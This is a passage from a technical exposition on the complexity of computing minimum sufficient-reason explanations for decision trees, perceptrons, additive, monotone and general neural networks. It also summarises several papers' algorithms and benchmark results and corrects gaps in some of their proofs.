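Trees are easier than perceptrons for another problem that Barceló and colleagues considered, counting the completions with output 1. For a tree, we can do this by working up from the leaves, but for a perceptron it is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the assignments that make a formula true. They also considered finding the fewest features that we must change to reverse a decision, which takes polynomial time for both trees and perceptrons but is NP-complete for MLPs. In a tree, the answer is the size of the smallest difference set.

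The table compares the worst cases within each class, not a particular tree with a particular network. As Kozachinskiy (2023) notes in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, we can convert any tree into a logic circuit in polynomial time, and then convert the circuit into an MLP. The network has the same sufficient reasons as the tree, so anyone who still has the tree can use it to find them. MLPs are harder in general because we usually have only the weights, and there may be no small equivalent tree.

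A simple perceptron may have no small equivalent decision tree. In a majority vote over 101 features, no path can end until it has found 51 features that vote the same way, so every leaf is at least 51 tests deep. The tree therefore has at least 2⁵¹ leaves, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, while the perceptron needs only 101 weights and a bias. Even a linear-time check is impractical on a tree of that size.

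## Additive and monotone networks

For a perceptron, searching for a minimum sufficient reason is easy because each feature contributes separately to the sum. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is also easy, because the sign of a feature's weight shows which of its values counts most against the decision. A network with hidden layers can have one of these properties without the other. Features still contribute separately in an additive network, and the worst value of each feature is still known in a monotone network.

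### One small network per feature

A neural additive model (NAM) passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = step(b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)).

Each fᵢ can be any function that a ReLU network can compute. For example, a lender's model could give its highest score for age to applicants in their forties, which a perceptron with a single weight for age can't do.

If every feature is binary, a NAM is a perceptron, because each fᵢ takes only two values. The two differ only when some features have more than two values, as numerical features do. Even then, the gain from fixing a feature doesn't depend on which other features are fixed, so the features with the largest gains form a minimum reason, as they do for a perceptron.

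The difficulty is computing the gains, since the lowest point of a single curve can be hard to find. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, prove this by packing a whole truth assignment into one number. Take a whole number r from 0 to 7, which has three binary digits. The first digit is

relu(r − 3) − relu(r − 4),

which is 1 if r is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting four times this digit from r leaves a number with two digits, and we can repeat the step. (The paper's own formula turns 4 into 011 instead of 100, but the version here avoids this.) The rest of the network then evaluates a logical formula on the digits. If r is not a whole number, some digits may be fractions, so the proof adds a term that ensures the extreme value of the output occurs at digits of 0 or 1. Finding that value reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. The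 sufficiency check is therefore coNP-hard even for a NAM with one numerical feature.

### Sorting by approximate gains

To sort the features, we only need to know which gains are larger. For a decision with output 1, the algorithm by Bassan and colleagues works as follows:

1. Use a verifier to find a lower and an upper bound on each feature's gain.
2. While the ranges of two features overlap, halve them by asking the verifier whether each gain can exceed the midpoint of its range.
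3. Sort the features from the largest gain to the smallest.
4. Find the smallest k for which fixing the first k features is sufficient, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values of k and checking the full network each time.

Suppose an applicant's score is 5 and the lender approves any score of at least 0.

| Feature | First bounds on the gain | After one more query |
|---|---|---|
| income | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
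| debt | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| age | 1 to 1.5 | not needed |
| savings | 0 to 0.8 | not needed |

The order is now certain. A set is sufficient if the gains of the free features add up to at most 5. With nothing fixed, they add up to at least 7, so the empty set is not sufficient. With income fixed, the total is between 3 and 5.3. It could be above or below 5, so the algorithm has to check the full network. If the check shows that income is sufficient, income alone is a minimum reason.

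The number of queries for one feature grows with log(w/g), where w is the width of its first range and g is the gap to its nearest neighbour in the order, so nearly equal gains take longer to separate. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of verifier calls is still at most linear in the size of the model in bits, and give a logarithmic worst-case lower bound. For MLPs in general, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if even a polynomial number of calls were enough.

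The logarithmic number of queries claimed in the paper assumes one processor per feature. In practice, three calls per feature were often enough to determine the order. For 30 features, that makes 90 calls on one-feature networks and about five on the full network, whereas the deletion algorithm makes 30 calls on the full network. The method therefore makes more queries in total but saves time because most of them are on smaller networks.

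Bassan and colleagues compared their method with deletion on three datasets, using 50 inputs with a limit of 600 seconds each. Free features could move by at most 0.5 on a normalized scale, or 0.01 for Breast Cancer. One version of deletion tried the features in a fixed order, and the other started with those that affect the output least. Each entry gives the average number of features in the reason and the average time.

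| Method | Breast Cancer (30 features) | CREDIT (20 features) | FICO HELOC (23 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorting | 4.0 in 36 s | 3.8 in 133 s | 5.6 in 318 s |
| deletion, fixed order | 16.6 in 635 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 15.6 in 146 s |
| deletion, least sensitive first | 16.3 in 637 s | 3.8 in 408 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

The time limit probably explains part of the large difference in size on Breast Cancer. Deletion took more than 600 seconds on average there, so many runs must have stopped before trying every feature. On CREDIT, a good deletion order gave reasons almost as short as the minimum, but took three times as long. On HELOC, a creditworthiness dataset, sorting was the slowest method but gave much shorter reasons.

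People usually interpret NAMs by plotting each curve from sampled points. Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds per input, but only 31% of the resulting sets on CREDIT and 25% on HELOC were sufficient. Sampling can miss a narrow dip in a curve that may be enough to reverse the decision.

### Parts that read several features

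A NAM cannot represent a rule in which a guarantor counts only if she has collateral. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study sums of smaller networks that can each take several features as input. The order of such a sum is the largest number of features that any of its smaller networks takes.

The rule (x₁ AND x₅) OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄), on which sorting failed earlier, has a network of order two:

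score = 3 relu(x₁ + x₅ − 1) + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3.

The first part depends on features 1 and 5, and each of the others depends on one feature. Features 1 and 5 have no separate gains to sort by, but for every choice of free features we can compute how much each part can lose. The score at 11111 is 3, so the total loss must be at most 3.

| Part | Free features | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| features 1 and 5 | none | 0 |
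| features 1 and 5 | 1, 5 or both | 3 |
| feature 2, 3 or 4 | none | 0 |
| feature 2, 3 or 4 | that feature | 1 |

Freeing features 2, 3 and 4 reduces the worst-case margin by exactly 3 and leaves {1,5} fixed. Freeing any four features reduces it by at least 5, so {1,5} is a minimum reason.

The method works because no two parts share a feature. If parts overlap, Refaeli and colleagues merge them into groups that share no features. A group of s features has 2ˢ possible sets of free features, so the method is practical only if all the groups are small. When they are, it finds a true minimum reason, and the number of rounds of verifier queries is linear in the size of the network.

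They use an integer program to choose which features to free, but a simpler method would work for separate groups. For each group and each number j, we record the smallest loss from freeing j features of the group. We then go through the groups one at a time, updating the smallest total loss for each total number of free features. This takes polynomial time once we know the losses. If every group has one feature, the method reduces to sorting the losses.

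### Why overlapping parts are hard

Merging fails if many parts overlap. In a network with a part for every pair of features, the only group is the full set of features.

Refaeli and colleagues state that for some constant k, finding a minimum reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if no part reads more than k features. Their proof has a gap because it starts from a version of Shortest Implicant Core in which every term has at most a constant number of literals, but one of these terms contains every variable. Such a formula has only a constant number of variables, so we could solve this version by trying every assignment.

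The claim is nevertheless true, and we can prove it from the standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem: do some values of x₁, …, xₘ make a formula ψ true for all values of y? We can assume that ψ is an OR of M terms with at most three literals each. As before, replace each xᵢ with two features, pᵢ for "xᵢ is true" and qᵢ for "xᵢ is false", and let

score = (number of true terms) − 1 − M × (number of pairs with pᵢ = qᵢ = 0).

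Each part reads at most three features. The input sets every pᵢ and qᵢ to 1 and every y variable to 0, and we ask for a sufficient reason with at most m features. (If the network returns 0 on this input, no choice of x makes ψ true when all the y variables are 0, so the answer to the original problem is no.)

If a set leaves both features of some pair free, both can be 0, which makes the score negative. A sufficient reason with at most m features must therefore fix exactly one feature from each pair and no other features, which amounts to choosing values for x. In the worst case, the other feature of each pair is 0, and the score is then at least 0 exactly when ψ is true. So the set is sufficient exactly when the chosen x makes ψ true for all y.

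For example, let ψ be the formula x = y. The score is then py + q(1 − y) − 1, minus 2 if p = q = 0. Fixing p alone fails when q = y = 0, and fixing q alone fails when p = 0 and y = 1. No single feature is sufficient, which matches the fact that no value of x equals both values of y.

Parts that read only two features are already enough for hardness. We can replace a product abc of three literals with

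wc + ab − 2aw − 2bw + 3w,

where w is a new yes/no feature. The lowest value of this expression over w = 0 and w = 1 is exactly abc, so the worst case does not change.

### Letting the parts disagree

Refaeli and colleagues use a stricter definition to handle overlapping parts. A set of features is strongly sufficient if fixing it keeps the decision the same even when each part chooses its own values for the free features. In their example, one part reads features 1 and 2, and the other reads features 2 and 3. The input is 101, and we fix features 1 and 3.

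| Value of feature 2 | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The set {1,3} is sufficient because the score is 1 whether the remaining feature is 0 or 1. It is not strongly sufficient, because the first part could use 0 for that feature while the second uses 1, which gives −4. No real input gives a feature two values, so strong sufficiency can rule out a set that is sufficient. Every strongly sufficient set is still sufficient, because the definition covers all real completions.

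The total loss is now the sum of the separate losses of the parts, even if they overlap. An integer program can then find a smallest strongly sufficient set. It has two kinds of yes/no variable:

- bᵢ is 1 if feature i is fixed.
- c(T,U) is 1 if U is the set of free features in part T.

The constraints select exactly one U for each part, make every bᵢ agree with those choices, and keep the total loss within the score. The objective is to minimize the sum of the bᵢ. A part that depends on two features needs four variables of the second kind, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

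The verifier gives only bounds on the losses, so the algorithm solves the program twice. The solution found with the upper bounds is strongly sufficient, and the size of the solution found with the lower bounds is at most the true minimum. If the two solutions have the same size, the first is a minimum. Otherwise, the algorithm narrows the bounds and tries again, finishing after at most linearly many rounds.

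### Results on networks with interactions

Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine tabular datasets, letting free features move by at most 0.1 on a standardized scale. For networks with a part for every pair of features, the smallest strongly sufficient sets had fewer features on average than those from both deletion baselines on only four datasets. The method was the fastest on eight datasets. On Diabetes, which has eight features, its reasons averaged 0.82 features, while the ordinary minimum reasons found by brute-force search averaged 0.62.

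For one heart patient, the method returned five features and deletion returned eight. This result proves that no set of four or fewer features is *strongly* sufficient. A smaller ordinary reason might still exist, although the paper describes the result as proof that no explanation with four or fewer features exists.

With small separate groups, the reasons are true minimum reasons. They were the shortest on all nine datasets, and the method was the fastest on seven. Here are the average sizes for five of the nine, as a percentage of all features.

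| Dataset | Features | Minimum reason | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22 | 21% in 710 s | 55% in 2,991 s | 62% in 3,216 s |
| German Credit | 20 | 31% in 216 s | 66% in 3,064 s | 55% in 1,620 s |
| COMPAS | 13 | 20% in 40 s | 32% in 1,334 s | 24% in 168 s |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 1.6% in 46 s | 2.4% in 172 s | 1.7% in 166 s |
| California Housing | 8 | 15.7% in 50 s | 16.9% in 10 s | 15.8% in 10 s |

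Many of the deletion runs on HELOC and German Credit probably reached the one-hour limit, which would exaggerate the difference in size. On Breast Cancer and California Housing, where deletion was quick, it found reasons very close to the minimum size.

Keeping the groups small lowers accuracy on some datasets but not others. On California Housing, a NAM without interactions was 86.2% accurate, one with small groups was 87.8% accurate, and one with all pairs was 88.9% accurate. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, small groups did better than all pairs, and on Heart Disease all three models tied.

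The method slows down quickly as groups get larger. On Bike Sharing, raising the order from two to four and the largest group from four features to six improved accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%, but reduced the share of inputs on which the method finished within an hour from essentially all to 32%.

Refaeli and colleagues also detected the main interactions in an ordinary network and trained an additive network with only those interactions. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on Diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% on Heart Disease. The new networks had groups of at most four features, and the method finished on every input. However, the reasons it found are guaranteed only for the new network.

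### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising a feature never changes the output from 1 to 0. An MLP with no negative weights is monotone, whatever its biases. The loan network is an example.

To check a reason for an approval, we set every free feature to its lowest value and run the network once. If the network still approves, it approves every other completion too. For {2,3} at 1111, this completion is 0110, which the network refuses, so {2,3} is not a sufficient reason. For a refusal, we set the free features to their highest values. The deletion algorithm therefore needs only one run of the network per feature and no solver.

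The fast check also puts the search for a minimum reason in NP. For the input 1111, the worst completion of a set S keeps the features in S at 1 and sets the rest to 0, so S is sufficient exactly when the network accepts that completion. A minimum reason corresponds to an accepted input with the fewest ones, and a MILP solver can search for such an input without considering all completions of each candidate.

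But the search is still NP-hard. Take the monotone rule

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₂ AND x₃)

at the input 000, where the output is 0. In the worst completion, every free feature is 1. The output stays 0 exactly when each AND contains at least one fixed feature. The set {2} is enough, and {1,3} is another subset-minimal reason, which deletion returns if it tries feature 2 first.

The sufficient reasons for a monotone OR of ANDs at the all-zeros input are exactly the hitting sets of its ANDs. Any collection of nonempty sets can serve as the ANDs, and one hidden unit with weights of 1 can compute each AND. A minimum reason is then a minimum hitting set, so the problem is NP-complete even for monotone MLPs with one hidden layer.

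For the same kind of rule, it is easy to find a minimum sufficient reason for an approval at the all-ones input. In the worst completion, every free feature is 0, so a sufficient reason must contain all the features of at least one AND. The features of the shortest AND therefore form a minimum reason.

Monotonicity rules out any function in which raising a feature increases the output in some cases and decreases it in others, such as "exactly one of x₁ and x₂". If raising a feature always decreases the output, as with debt, we can reverse the feature's scale. Image classifiers are a poor fit because brightening a pixel may complete one digit and spoil another.

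Banning negative weights is even more restrictive when features are numerical. The network's score is then convex, so if it refuses two applicants, it must also refuse any applicant whose features are the average of theirs. For example, a lender could not use it to refuse one applicant with only income and another with only savings, but approve someone with half the first applicant's income and half the second's savings. Monotone networks with some negative weights can represent such a rule, but someone has to prove they are monotone.

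### What each restriction removes

Bassan and colleagues point out that monotone networks make sufficiency easier to certify but leave minimality difficult, while NAMs do the opposite. A perceptron has both advantages because it is additive and, once we reverse the features that have negative weights, monotone. The table assumes numerical features for the additive networks and binary features for the monotone ones.

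| Network | Sufficiency check | Finding a minimum reason | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | coNP-complete | polynomially many oracle calls | scores with any interaction between features |
| additive, small separate groups | coNP-complete | polynomially many oracle calls | scores with interactions between groups |
| additive, overlapping pairs | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | scores with interactions among three or more features |
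| monotone | one run of the network | NP-complete | features that help in some cases and hurt in others |

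## How the complexity changes with the definition of sufficiency

Restricting the network to be additive or monotone makes some of the computation easier. Changing what a reason has to guarantee can also make it easier, without restricting the network. If the free features can take any real values, finding a minimum reason for an MLP is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It becomes NP-complete if each free feature has a single replacement value, and coNP-complete if the same set of features has to determine the output for every input.

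### Real-valued features

The hardness proof by Barceló and colleagues uses a network that simulates a logical formula on yes/no features. On fractional values, such a network can stop following the formula. For example,

(x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR NOT x₁

is a tautology, and one network for it is

a = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), b = relu(x₁ − x₂), output = step(a + b − x₁).

The sum inside the step function is 0 on all four yes/no inputs, so the output is 1 for each and the empty set is a sufficient reason. But at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, both hidden units are 0, the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0. The empty set is therefore not sufficient with real-valued features, so the network gives the wrong answer about the formula.

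Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, solve this by adding neurons that measure how far each feature is from a yes/no value:

dᵢ = | |xᵢ − ½| − ½ |.

This is the distance from xᵢ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, because |t| = relu(t) + relu(−t). (The paper prints a minus sign between the two terms, which would simply give t.)

The new network has one score for "yes" and one for "no", and a tie counts as "no". Let g be the value that the original network computes for the formula, which is 0 or 1 on yes/no inputs. The "yes" score exceeds the "no" score by

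|g| + d₁ + … + dₙ.

This is never negative, and it is 0 only if every feature is 0 or 1 and the formula is false. The new network therefore answers "no" only on those inputs. For example, at (0.5, 0.5) the two distances add up to 1, so the answer is "yes" whatever g is.

The reduction uses an input whose answer is "yes", and fractional completions can no longer change that answer. The sufficient reasons are therefore the same as for yes/no features, so the problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-hard. It also remains in Σ₂ᵖ, because Sälzer and Lange's method of guessing which ReLU units are active keeps the sufficiency check in coNP.

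Even a rough approximation is hard to compute. Bassan and colleagues show that for any constant c below ½, finding a reason at most nᶜ times as long as the minimum is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, where n is the number of features. The corresponding result for Shortest Implicant Core holds for any c below 1. The bound on c halves because the reduction copies variables, which can roughly square the number of features.

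### Limiting how far features can move

Many verification tools let each free feature move by at most ε from its value in the input. The reduction still works if ε is at least 1, because a feature that is 0 or 1 in the input can then reach the other value.

A smaller ε does not make the worst case easier. We can use 0 and ε as the two feature values instead of 0 and 1, and have the network first divide every feature by ε, so finding a minimum reason is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard for ε = 0.01.

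For a given network, however, a smaller ε can shorten the reasons. The loan network approves when x₁ + h − 1 ≥ 0, where h = relu(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2). Its subset-minimal reasons for 1111 depend on ε as follows.

| ε | Subset-minimal reasons |
|---|---|
| at most 1/4 | empty set |
| above 1/4, up to 1/3 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| above 1/3, up to 1/2 | {1}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {3,4} |
| above 1/2, up to 1 | {1}, {2,3,4} |
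| above 1 | {1} |

At ε = 0.3, for example, all four features can fall to 0.7. Then h is 0.1 and the sum is −0.2, so the empty set is not sufficient. Fixing any one feature raises the lowest possible sum to 0.1, so savings alone are a sufficient reason. This only means that small changes to the other features would not lead to a refusal, and it does not cover an applicant with no guarantor.

In the last row, {2,3,4} is not sufficient because feature 1 can take values below 0, which make no sense for a yes/no fact about an applicant. Limiting every feature to the range from 0 to 1 would make {2,3,4} sufficient again.

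### One baseline for the free features

Some explanation methods give each free feature a single replacement value, called a baseline. The baseline might be black for an image, or the mask token that stands for a missing word in a text. A set S of features is a baseline reason if the output stays the same when the features in S keep their values and all the others take their baseline values.

We can check whether a set of features is a baseline reason by running the network once. The set is therefore a short proof that a small baseline reason exists, so the decision version of finding a minimum one is in NP.

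For the loan rule with baseline 0000, the baseline reasons for 1111 are the same nine sets as before, because the rule is monotone and setting the free features to 0 gives the worst completion. For refusals, the new definition guarantees very little, because the lender refuses the baseline and so the empty set is a baseline reason for every refusal.

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a minimum baseline reason is NP-hard by reducing SAT to it. Take a formula φ with n variables. If φ is true when every variable is 1, it is satisfiable and we are done. Otherwise, convert

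φ OR (x₁ AND … AND xₙ)

into an MLP. Take the all-ones input and the all-zeros baseline, and ask for a baseline reason with at most n − 1 features.

The added AND makes the network return 1 on this input. If we keep fewer than n features at 1 and set the rest to 0, the AND is false and the output depends only on φ. Each set of features corresponds to one assignment, so a baseline reason of the required size exists exactly when φ is satisfiable.

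For example, let φ be the condition that exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true. Then {1} is a baseline reason, because the assignment 10 satisfies φ. If we also require x₁ and x₂ to be equal, no assignment satisfies φ, and only the full set {1,2} is a baseline reason.

The paper also claims that for any c below 1, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of nᶜ of the minimum. The proof uses the problem of finding a graph's largest clique, a set of vertices that are all connected to each other. But the features in the reason correspond to the vertices outside the clique, and minimizing their number is a vertex cover problem, which is easy to approximate within a factor of 2.

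The claim is still true, because we can add features that do not appear in φ to the final AND. If φ has 10 variables and we add 990 features, the minimum baseline reason has at most 10 features when φ is satisfiable and all 1,000 when it isn't. We can widen the gap as far as the claim requires by adding more features.

### Why deletion can stop too early

Adding a feature to an ordinary sufficient reason only removes completions, so the reason stays sufficient. With a baseline, there is only one completion, and adding a feature can change it, so the reason may no longer be sufficient.

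Suppose the lender ignores the guarantor if an applicant has a steady income but no savings, which it takes as a sign of overspending. The rule becomes

(x₁ AND (NOT x₂ OR x₃)) OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄).

For the input 1111 and baseline 0000, {1} is a baseline reason because the lender approves 1000. Adding feature 2 gives {1,2}, which is not a baseline reason because the lender refuses 1100. Adding feature 3 gives {1,2,3}, which is a baseline reason because the lender approves 1110.

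The deletion algorithm relies on the fact that a feature it has to keep can never become removable later. That is no longer true:

| Feature tried | Set to check | Input to run | Decision | S afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {1,2,3} | 1110 | approve | {1,2,3} |
| 3 | {1,2} | 1100 | refuse | {1,2,3} |
| 2 | {1,3} | 1010 | approve | {1,3} |
| 1 | {3} | 0010 | refuse | {1,3} |

The algorithm kept feature 3 only because feature 2 was still fixed at the time. A second pass would remove it and leave {1}.

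Extra passes do not always help. Suppose instead that the guarantor counts only if features 2 and 3 are equal. Deleting features in the same order now stops at {1,2,3}. Removing any one of these features leads to a refusal, but removing features 2 and 3 together gives the input 1000, which the lender approves.

If no single feature can be removed from an ordinary reason, no group of features can be removed either. With baseline reasons, a group may be removable even when no single feature is. Repeating the deletion pass until nothing changes takes at most about n² runs of the network and ensures that no single feature can be removed. But finding a baseline reason that contains no smaller one is NP-hard. In the SAT reduction, the full set of features contains a smaller baseline reason exactly when φ is satisfiable.

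A third definition of sufficiency requires the decision to stay the same with a given probability when the free features are drawn at random. Finding a minimum reason is even harder under this definition.

### Sets that determine the output for every input

Under the definitions so far, a sufficient reason explains one decision. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) also considers sets of features that determine every decision a classifier makes. A set S is a global sufficient reason if any two inputs that agree on S have the same output.

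For the loan rule x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄), the only global reason is {1,2,3,4}. The set {1} fails because having a guarantor (feature 1) ensures approval, but lacking one doesn't settle the decision. Inputs 0111 and 0000 both lack a guarantor, yet the first is approved and the second is rejected.

Bassan and colleagues prove that every classifier has exactly one subset-minimal global reason. To see why, we call a feature essential if changing it alone changes the output for some input. A global reason must contain every essential feature, because otherwise two inputs could agree on every feature in the set and still have different outputs.

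The essential features are also sufficient. If two inputs agree on all of them, we can turn one into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time. None of these changes affects the output, so it is the same for both inputs. The set of essential features is therefore the only subset-minimal global reason and the smallest one.

This changes the complexity in different ways for the three main types of classifier.

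| Task | Perceptron | Decision tree | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a set for one input | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Check a set for every input | coNP-complete | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Minimum reason for one input | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Minimum reason for every input | coNP-complete | polynomial time | coNP-complete |

For decision trees and MLPs, the smallest set of features that is sufficient for all inputs is easier to find than the smallest set that is sufficient for one input, but for perceptrons it is harder.

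### Why the order reverses

Finding a minimum sufficient reason for one input is a hitting set problem. It is hard because a difference set can contain several features, and fixing any one of them excludes the counterexample. For example, we can exclude the counterexample 0110 to the input 1111 by fixing either feature 1 or feature 4.

A global reason must also separate 1111 from 0110, but it has to separate other pairs of inputs too. If we change 1111 to 0110 one feature at a time, we might pass through 1110. The decision changes between 1110 and 0110, which differ only in feature 1, so every global reason must contain feature 1. In the same way, any two inputs with different outputs differ in at least one essential feature. The hitting set problem then involves no choices, because we must take every essential feature and don't need any others.

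The deletion algorithm therefore always finds the minimum global reason, whatever order it tries the features in. For an MLP, this takes only n calls to an oracle.

The yes/no version of the problem is to decide whether an MLP has a global reason with at most k features. It is in coNP because a no-answer has a short proof, which lists k + 1 essential features and, for each, an input on which changing that feature changes the output. The problem is also coNP-hard, because for k = 0 it amounts to deciding whether the network always gives the same output.

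For a decision tree, we can do the check without an oracle by comparing each approving leaf with each refusing leaf. S is a global reason exactly when, for every pair, the paths to the two leaves take different branches at some feature in S. A tree with 100 leaves has at most 2,500 such pairs.

Choosing features for a perceptron was already easy because sorting them was enough, so having only one candidate helps little. Checking sufficiency becomes harder, because a global check has to consider every sum the fixed features could produce, whereas when we explain a single input, we know what they add to the sum.

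Bassan and colleagues show that this is hard using the subset sum problem. Given whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a target t, they build a perceptron with these numbers as weights, an extra feature with weight ½, and bias −(t + ¼). The extra feature can change the output only if the weights of the other active features add up to exactly t, because the score is then −¼ without it and ¼ with it. If the sum is t + 1 or more, the score is positive either way, and if it is t − 1 or less, the score is negative either way.

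With the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and t = 7, no choice of numbers adds up to the target, so the first three features form a global reason. With t = 8, the choice 3 + 5 makes the extra feature essential. In fact, all four features are then essential:

- With 3, 5 and the extra feature on, the score is ¼. Turning off any one of them makes it negative.
- With only 3 and 5 on, the score is −¼. Turning on 6 makes it positive.

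The smallest global reason therefore has four features for t = 8 but at most three for t = 7, so finding its size is also coNP-hard. This hardness depends on weights with many digits, as it does for two perceptrons that vote.

However, Bassan and colleagues note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that global reasons often include nearly all the features, because a feature can be left out only if it never affects a decision. Global reasons are more useful for confirming that a classifier ignores a feature, such as an applicant's gender, than for explaining why it refused an application.

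### Training a network to give its own reasons

Under all these definitions, finding a minimum sufficient reason for a decision by an already trained network is hard. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues instead train the network to output a small set of features along with its prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training.

The network has an extra output between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the set S. During training, each input goes through the network twice. The first pass gives the prediction and S. For the second pass, the features in S keep their values and the others change. Training minimizes

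L = L_pred + λL_faith + ξL_card.

- L_pred measures the error of the prediction against the correct label.
- L_faith measures how far the second prediction is from the class chosen in the first pass.
- L_card is the sum of the extra outputs, which favours small sets. Without this term, the network could always select every feature.

Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tuned ξ, which controls the trade-off between small sets and sets that preserve the prediction.

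The kind of sufficiency determines how the other features change. They can take baseline or random values, or an attack can search for values within ε that change the prediction. In the main image experiments, the attack took ten steps along the gradient of the error, with ε = 0.12.

The table compares the results with three heuristic methods applied to networks trained in the usual way. Each entry gives the average share of pixels in the set, the average time per image, and the share of test images on which the set withstood the attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

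| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subset training | 1.4%, 1 µs, 99.3% | 13.0%, 10 µs, 90.4% | 0.5%, 100 µs, 80.9% |
| Anchors | 9.0%, 0.1 s, 97.5% | 20.9%, 0.8 s, 86.5% | 20.3%, 119 s, 88.9% |
| SIS | 2.4%, 4.3 s, 98.1% | 0.9%, 195 s, 84.6% | 0.2%, 262 s, 77.3% |
| Gradient search | 40.4%, 1.1 s, 97.6% | 60.7%, 15 s, 92.4% | 79.0%, 267 s, 90.9% |

The network produces the set in the same pass as the prediction, which saves a great deal of time. The sets are not always the best, though. On ImageNet, they were far smaller than those from Anchors but failed under attack more often.

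Most of the computation happens during training, which took about six times as long as usual on MNIST, seven times on CIFAR-10 and four times on ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

The sets were larger on text. On IMDB film reviews, the network kept 29% of the words on average and replaced the rest with mask tokens, and the prediction stayed the same for 98% of the reviews. SIS did almost as well with 23% of the words. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the network kept 39% of the words and preserved 96% of the predictions, while SIS kept 13% and preserved 49%.

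A set that is sufficient under one definition can fail under another. On MNIST, the network trained against attacks produced sets that withstood the attack 99.3% of the time, but only 11.8% of its predictions stayed the same when all pixels outside the set were turned black. The training did not cover this change, because black is often much further than 0.12 from a pixel's original brightness.

These results are consistent with the hardness proofs, which concern finding minimum reasons for any given network. Here the training changes the network, so the method cannot explain the decisions of a network already in use, and the table compares explanations of different networks.

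The method does not prove that a set is sufficient within ε, because an attack can miss a counterexample. The 99.3% is therefore an upper bound on the share of MNIST sets that are sufficient. When sufficiency is defined with a baseline, one extra run of the network can check whether a set is sufficient. But under every definition, L_card only encourages small sets, and the method does not show that a particular set is minimum or even subset-minimal.

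A verifier could supply some of the missing proof for the MNIST sets, which average about 11 pixels. If it confirmed that a set was sufficient within ε, the deletion algorithm could start from that set and make about 11 further checks instead of 784. The resulting set would be subset-minimal but might not be minimum.
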